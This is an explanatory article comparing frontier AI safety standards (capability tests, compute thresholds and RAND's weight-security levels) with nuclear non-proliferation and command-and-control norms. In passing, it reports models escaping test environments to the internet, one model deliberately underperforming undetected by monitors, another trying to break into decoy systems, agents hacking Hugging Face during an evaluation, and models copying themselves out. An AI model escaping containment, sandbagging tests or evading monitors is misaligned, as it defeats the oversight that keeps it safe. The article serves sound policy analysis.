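# Baseline safety and security standards for frontier AI, compared with nuclear arms-control norms

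## Background: frontier AI, standards and nuclear norms

Baseline standards for frontier AI are minimum technical or procedural requirements that governments, companies and researchers want every developer of the most capable AI systems to meet. The usual proposals are tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of models against theft, limits on their spread, human authority over consequential actions, incident reporting and outside inspection. Many of these measures have nuclear precedents. Some resemble the treaties and inspections that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and others resemble the locks and procedures that keep existing weapons under authorised control.

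### Frontier models, weights and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Ferguson (2026) described two races, one among around five American companies, led by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and another between the United States and China, which has its own competing companies.

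Some researchers instead define the frontier by danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term for highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. The two definitions mostly cover the same models. But under the other definition, a model that could help someone make a pathogen stops counting as frontier once better models appear, even though their arrival doesn't make it any safer.

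A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download a copy. Training and running a model both require processing power, known as compute. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute comes from specialised chips that few parties own in large numbers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's supply at more than two-thirds.

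Governments worry about the theft of model weights because a thief who copies them gets the result of the whole development effort, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice. The thief also doesn't have to keep the developer's safety measures. Klyman and Piliero point out that fine-tuning, here a little extra training on dangerous data, cheaply removes the common ones.

People can misuse an AI model without stealing it. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, market manipulation and false information among the harms that experts fear, and notes that these would come from people using a released model maliciously.

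Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developers set. This has already happened on a small scale. According to a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that the news site Minval carried in Russian, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that advanced models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. The disclosures alarmed Washington, but the essay calls their significance ambiguous because the incidents have caused no large-scale damage.

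### Standards, norms, laws and treaties

A standard describes what a developer should do. The other three words describe what, if anything, makes the developer do it.

The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 is an example of a specific standard with little to enforce it. As the editors' introduction to Ferguson describes it, the order asks, but does not appear to require, some AI companies to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before public release.

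A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, which may hold without a treaty or a court. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A president who ignored the agreement would face anger and suspicion, but not legal proceedings. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, treats the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus.

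A law binds everyone within a jurisdiction. For example, companies that put models on the European market must follow the European Union's AI Act or face fines. A treaty binds the states that join it. The Outer Space Treaty forbids its members to station nuclear weapons in space and, as Klyman and Piliero stress, holds each state responsible for what its companies do there. The same safety test could take each of these forms in turn, starting as a company's habit and ending as a clause in a treaty.

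### Two families of nuclear norms

Non-proliferation is the effort to stop more parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its central agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, under which most states agree not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects these states' nuclear material to check that none of it goes into weapons.

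The second family of norms concerns states that already have nuclear weapons. Command and control means the people, procedures and devices that govern the use of these weapons. It must meet the "always/never" requirement that a weapon always works when the proper authority orders its use and never works otherwise. The weapons must remain usable even after an enemy strike has cut communications, because an adversary that doubts it would face retaliation may be more willing to attack. Command and control must also prevent a fire in a bomber, a thief, a mistaken warning or an officer acting alone from causing an unauthorized launch or detonation.

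Ensuring that nuclear weapons "always" work when ordered conflicts with ensuring that they are "never" used without authorisation. Locks that make unauthorised use harder can also jam or cause delay when the order is real. Measures that speed up a response, such as giving launch authority to commanders in the field, mean that more people could fire without an order. A state that fears a surprise attack will tend to favour "always" and accept a greater risk of unauthorised use.

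AI developers similarly want a model to carry out legitimate instructions reliably and to do nothing gravely harmful, whether for a thief, for a malicious customer or on its own initiative. They face the same trade-off, since a model that refuses too much loses customers. But a warhead sits idle for almost its entire life under one chain of command, while a commercial model acts all day for millions of people, most of whom its developer knows nothing about, so "never" has to hold during constant use. AI also has no counterpart to the single valid order that separates a permitted nuclear detonation from a forbidden one.

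The main AI standards pair off with nuclear practice roughly as follows.

| AI standard | Nuclear counterpart | Failure that both guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests and risk thresholds | Safety rules under which a plant's operator must show that risks stay below set limits | A dangerous system enters service before anyone has checked it |
| Protection of model weights | Guarding of warheads and bomb-grade material | Theft |
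| Limits on passing on models and chips | The NPT and export controls | Spread to more parties |
| Locks, joint authorisation and shutdown | Coded locks on weapons; rules that two people must act together | Use without authority |
| Human decision over force | Human decision to launch | A machine starts or escalates a war |
| Incident reports and shared safety methods | Hotlines and exchanges of safety technology between rivals | An accident that a rival takes for an attack, or that others repeat |
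| Audits and outside evaluators | IAEA inspections | Undetected cheating |

### Where the comparison came from

Scholars were drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history by 2015, when Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed. Bill Gates made the comparison in 2019, and it became common in politics after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That same month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has likened himself to Szilárd, according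 to the *Foreign Affairs* essay.

People who liken AI to nuclear weapons have drawn opposite policies from the comparison. Altman wants an inspectorate. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement modelled on the NPT, in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips. Others have concluded from the same history that AI is a race to be won. Gibbons cites a 2024 report to Congress that recommended trying to reach advanced AI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the present contest "Manhattan Project 2".

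Specialists in nuclear policy have recently joined the discussion with narrower aims. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues that people who want to verify limits on AI can learn from the long and difficult history of verifying limits on nuclear weapons.

### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, systematically reviewed the scholarly side of this debate. She searched two citation databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include the Cold War. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, works without recommendations, and works that only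 proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

Her first area, the early development of a transformative technology, covers the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 until soon after the war, when American plans to put atomic energy under international control failed. Toby Ord showed how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that AI developers cannot count on a long lead that would let them leave safety work to the end. Zaidi and Dafoe drew a more hopeful lesson, that great powers seriously discussed proposals between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have looked naive.

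In the second area, international security and strategy, scholars mostly reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole because AI is not a specific weapon, but they borrow the tools of nuclear strategy. Stafford and colleagues combined features of patent races with the security dilemma of an arms race, in which each side's efforts to protect itself threaten the other. In their model, spending on safety can raise total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, and competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

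The third area, international institutions and agreements, includes the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Most writers who discuss it stress its limits, such as the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. Baker is more optimistic and argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors focus on chips.

Domestic safety regulation is the fourth and newest area, and the work on it is the most optimistic. This work draws on the example of nuclear power and aviation regulators, liability law, and the reporting of accidents and near misses.

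Hatz's central finding is that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely similar. It gives analysts a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, which they can use to describe where AI differs. It also provides warnings, some of which come from the differences. If a policy worked for uranium because uranium is hard to hide, there is reason to doubt that it would work for software. The bold nuclear plans of the 1940s also make bold plans for AI easier to discuss.

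I think—no such claim needs more than the review can give.

The review shows how scholars use the comparison but cannot establish whether their advice is sound. Hatz's selection criteria also favoured people who thought nuclear history worth studying and drew recommendations from it. Imagining more possibilities can also help or harm, since this history includes the Manhattan Project as well as the plans for international control.

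### Objections to the analogy

Critics of the nuclear comparison most often object that AI is general-purpose. Horowitz and Kahn made this the core of their case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025). Klyman and Piliero explain that AI's beneficial and dangerous uses cannot be separated the way nuclear ones can. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so it can agree to give up those steps toward a weapon and still have the electricity. The United States has arrangements of this kind with nearly 50 countries. By contrast, an AI model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

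Governments built nuclear weapons and still hold them, whereas private companies are the main developers of AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. A state that signs an agreement on AI is therefore making promises about companies it may barely supervise. LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks.

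Another objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI models are digital. Intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing when reactors or centrifuges cross a border, but a file can cross unnoticed. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Gibbons quotes, says nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. This objection is very strong against controls on finished models but much weaker against controls on making them, because training still takes large numbers of physical chips. Klyman and Piliero concede this and call the dependence on finite physical inputs the one fortunate similarity.

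The *Foreign Affairs* essay also argues that admirers of the nuclear order overstate its record. In 1963 John F. Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine, but treaties and inspectors are not the only reason. According to Minval's text, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, accompanied by security guarantees, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. Luck also helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. If that account is right, even a perfect copy of the nuclear order would do less for AI than its advocates expect. The treaty may still have helped, since pressure works better when there is an agreed line to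 enforce.

AI and nuclear weapons also differ in public fear. Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned dread of the bomb into political action, and AI has had no such moment. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian retelling of the essay, also stresses this difference. But CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

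Most of these are objections to copying a nuclear institution in full, which few of the scholars in Hatz's review propose. The *Foreign Affairs* essay accepts history as a starting point and rejects it only as a template. Klyman and Piliero, who think the differences outweigh the similarities, still want the United States and China to share AI safety technology, as the United States once shared the design of coded weapon locks with the Soviet Union.

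## Capability tests and risk thresholds

In most company safety policies, the developer names a dangerous ability that a future model might have, tests new models for it, and commits in advance to certain protections if a model turns out to have it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this approach in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve such policies that existed by the end of 2025.

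### From a harm to a protection

Developers first define the harm they want to prevent, then identify the model capabilities that could cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale and testers can measure it. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Three capabilities met these conditions in the April 2025 version: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

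The list does not include help with nuclear weapons. A bomb-maker needs fissile material and special equipment as well as knowledge. Much of that knowledge is classified, so OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

Loss of control is harder to test for. Google DeepMind's policy, which METR quotes, sets an experimental threshold for it. A model reaches the first level when it has enough situational awareness and ability to get around basic oversight that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control.

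The next step is to describe the dangerous ability precisely. OpenAI uses two levels for biology. A model is "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice (someone with basic relevant training) create a known threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

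A model's help can only be measured against a baseline, and companies choose different ones. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Amazon with other public research and existing tools such as internet search. Because Amazon's baseline rises as public tools improve, a model can fall back under the threshold even though the pathogen it helps to make is as deadly as before.

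OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, it can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. Testers want to know what a determined attacker could extract, so they use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings, with the best available supporting software. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model. Getting a model to show everything it can do is called elicitation.

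OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. Safeguards must be in place before release if the finding is High, and during development if it is Critical, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model, because a model at that level could do harm from inside the company.

### Astra: from test result to required action

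OpenAI first applied its Critical level in the summer of 2026, to a model called Astra. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early results, it could no longer rule this out. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's actions and written reasoning during training and tests.

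OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

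*Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes the tests behind OpenAI's final decision that Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws and their solutions might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

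That finding required protection against misuse of the same skill by malicious customers and by the model acting without permission. To guard against malicious customers, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In a test set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. To guard against unauthorized actions by the model, it extended the kind of monitoring it ran internally, with automatic stops, to customers' use. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

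The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, but it is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own policy. For a Critical model, the 2025 policy requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, which the policy itself does not specify. OpenAI had expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. Instead, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, it was rewriting the policy when it already had Astra, and smaller-scale training continued in the meantime. In OpenAI's defence, "cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has reached", and it had described the protections by the time it declared the threshold crossed. Still, OpenAI was deciding what the highest level required when every extra requirement would delay its own product.

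### Counting compute instead

A regulator who waits for capability tests has to wait for a model to test. By then it may already be dangerous, and a thief may already have it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives this as the reason that governments use training compute as a stand-in. The developer can work it out before training starts:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

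For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider can compare this figure with the data centre's size and electricity use. A compute threshold also exempts small firms, since few companies can afford a run of this size.

| Rule | Compute figure | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
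|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk": model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025; the European Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; the heavier duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Publishing a safety framework and following it | In force since January 2026 |
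| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Duties close to California's | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The revoked order set a lower threshold for models trained on genetic data because its drafters thought such models could be worrying at a thousandth of the compute. Total compute is therefore a poor measure of danger unless one also knows what the model learned.

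Compute has other flaws as a proxy for capability. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation, and pass on much of the skill with a fraction of the compute. Models that reason at length before answering gain ability after the main training run, and OpenAI said in its 2025 policy that such advances unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Users can add further abilities by giving a model tools that the developer did not account for.

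Belfield assumes that capability will keep growing mainly with compute, and he accepts that his proposals are much less appealing if it does not. He also expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. But if the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year, models trained with any fixed amount become more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A threshold therefore cannot both keep the number of regulated companies small and keep the unregulated models harmless for long.

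The European law partly makes up for the weaknesses of a compute threshold. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Compute then serves to trigger scrutiny, which seems its best use, and test results determine what the developer has to do.

### What the existing texts require

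All twelve policies in METR's comparison include protections for released models and some form of accountability. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven, the fewest for any element, commit to eliciting a model's full abilities during tests. This is a serious gap because a company that doesn't try hard to elicit those abilities can get test results below almost any threshold.

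The thresholds also measure different things. Magic, a company that builds coding models, set one of its thresholds at the point where a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by a factor of ten. xAI required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. The xAI figures are exact, but they describe how the model behaves with its safeguards on. A model can pass while retaining all the dangerous knowledge, which someone who stole it could access by removing those safeguards.

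Anthropic has since moved away from exact tests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy matched capability levels with required protections and committed it to pause if it could not provide them in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, still has thresholds, but a developer whose model crosses one should make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

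Its threshold for automated research shows why. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. If compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold. At double speed, the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. But somebody has to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI and not from new staff or chips. An older, lower threshold covered automating an entry-level researcher's work. In February, discussing its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out a crossing of this older threshold was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like.

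California's SB 53 leaves these choices with the companies. A large developer must publish how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and then comply with its own document. The law does, however, define the harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's main policy sets a far higher bar of thousands of victims, so an attack that killed 500 people would count under the California law but could fall outside the policy. OpenAI addresses the difference in a separate document, published in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

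The safety chapter of the EU code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to meet their binding duties under the AI Act, covers the design of thresholds in more detail. Signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies still choose where to set the tiers, but the requirement to include an unreached tier is clever because it makes them decide what they would regard as worse before they have a product at that level to defend.

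China's approach starts from a catalogue of risks. A national standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and issued version 2.0 in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the framework's core is pairing specific risks with technical countermeasures, and highlights its call for a national safety assessment system. Carnegie adds that the science of measurement is immature in China, as it is everywhere else. The framework is guidance, so it resembles the European code more than SB 53.

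In all these texts the developer has a large say in whether its own model is too dangerous. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines American legislation that would change this. Developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, and evaluators would work inside the companies, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. In an earlier essay, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei listed cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research as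 the areas to test, and took aircraft inspection rather than nuclear inspection as his model.

His remaining proposal is that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve its successors. This is attractive because it depends much less on test scores. Officials would need to know that a model was stronger than the last one, but they wouldn't have to prove that it was dangerous. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

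Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports independently audited risk assessments but doubts that anyone can specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. Others think the plan is too weak in principle. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would need its own capability threshold.

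### Kilograms and scores

Nuclear inspectors also use a threshold, the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures are partly a convention, since the Nagasaki bomb held only about six kilograms of plutonium. But mass has a fixed unit, and a bomb can't be made without enough of the right material, so the threshold is both easy to check and closely tied to the danger. AI regulators have to rely on compute, which they can count but which is a weak indicator of danger, and on capability scores, which relate more directly to danger but have no fixed unit.

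Astra's results show how much a score depends on the test. A score of 100% is the highest the test allows and doesn't show how much more the model could do. The replacement test had 20 items, so each item accounts for five percentage points.

Unlike a measurement of plutonium's weight, the result of a capability test also depends on how hard testers work to elicit what the model can do. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. Anthropic disclosed, in a review of its first year under its policy, that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the effect on its conclusions was small.

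One odd difference from nuclear arms control is that an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was how often a model rated a random test item as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group. Models did better with transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than with transcripts of chats. This is a concern because many dangerous capabilities involve agents.

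The study measured only whether models recognise tests, not whether they cheat on them. But a model that can tell a test from real use could hold back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, in trials that pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without the monitors catching it. This possibility also makes some reassuring results harder to interpret. OpenAI built a decoy test with tempting security systems around very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but it would also have scored zero if it had recognised the decoy and held back.

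High and low scores should therefore be treated differently. If a model produces a working attack on a hardened browser, that proves it can build one, even if it detected that it was being tested. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have underperformed after detecting the test. Thresholds are thus more reliable as a reason to add protections than as a company's reason to do without them.

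Running a capability test can cause the harm it is meant to help prevent. In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers now have to contain a model as if it had the capability they are testing for.

Nuclear power offers a closer parallel than bomb material does. As Belfield notes, the builder and operator of a nuclear plant must submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe. Anthropic's "strong argument" is much the same idea, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases too. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case can combine a doubtful test score with evidence about monitoring and containment,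 so it does not depend on a single number. But reliable evidence is harder to get for AI. An engineer can test a valve thousands of times and expect the next one of the same make to behave similarly, whereas each new frontier model is a new design and may detect that it is being tested.

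## Protecting model weights from theft

Much of what OpenAI did to make Astra safe works only while OpenAI runs the model. Someone who stole the weights could run Astra on other computers, where OpenAI could not monitor or stop it. They could then remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning the model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

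The thief also avoids most of the cost of development. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost about half a cent per 750 words. Besides weights and chips, a thief needs only the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal.

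Model weights are easier to protect than a company's other secrets. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a valuable training method can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most employees who use the model never need direct access to the file. Even so, RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

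### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers wanted companies and governments to agree on what "secure" means. They interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees to a military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored how likely each of five kinds of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. For example, an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of succeeding by finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model, while the most capable state might have a more than 80% chance (RAND, 2024).

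RAND then defined one security level for each kind of attacker. Each defence is assigned to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method that the defence blocks, and every higher level includes it too.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
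| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can mount over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for employees, four layers |
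| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, parts and software from very few trusted makers, eight layers |

Employees are among the biggest risks to a company at SL2, but SL2 includes no measures aimed specifically at them. In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) quotes the lawyer John Carlin, who found that some smaller firms had never thought about the problem. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that stopping every insider is close to impossible.

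The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must reduce the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens. Public evidence probably cannot settle these disputes, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely" defeat its attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

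### A draft standard for the top level

RAND offered its security levels as a guide, not a compliance regime. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning the highest level into a standard. A first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion, years to work and expertise well ahead of anything public.

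Under the draft, a company does its research on a network with no outside connection. Within that network the weights sit in enclaves, each inside a single facility, where the only code that runs is code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing connection restricts how much data can leave, so a thief who gets past every other defence still has trouble removing the file:

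minimum time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. Limiting the connection to one megabyte a second would stretch the theft to 23 days and still allow more than 100,000 words of text through every second. But developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which have to exchange far more data than this limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues would make developers carry that data between buildings on encrypted drives, which they admit may rule out such training altogether.

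The draft also sorts employees into five tiers. Those in the lowest tier get baseline background checks. For the top two tiers, investigators interview employees and their references. Members of the highest tier accept intensive monitoring and restrictions after they leave the company. Only they may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and they must do so in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call this system the closest that a private firm can come to a government security clearance, but they leave open whether it is close enough. A company can't search an intelligence agency's files when it vets employees.

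The same screening does not help against a model that tries to copy itself to an outside system. The drafters treat this as a kind of insider threat and expect most defences against spies to help, but have not yet written any measures specifically for it.

The draft is meant to help companies reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level of protection, by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on the measures that take longest, such as shielded buildings and new chip designs. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, protecting data in memory still depends on the host computer's processor. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. But the isolated network is for research, training and internal use. RAND had already concluded that serving customers from an SL5 system would need further research, so a company that sells access to its best model over the internet cannot yet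 protect that model at SL5.

### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to its report in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither is fully at SL3. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic also maintained that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level.

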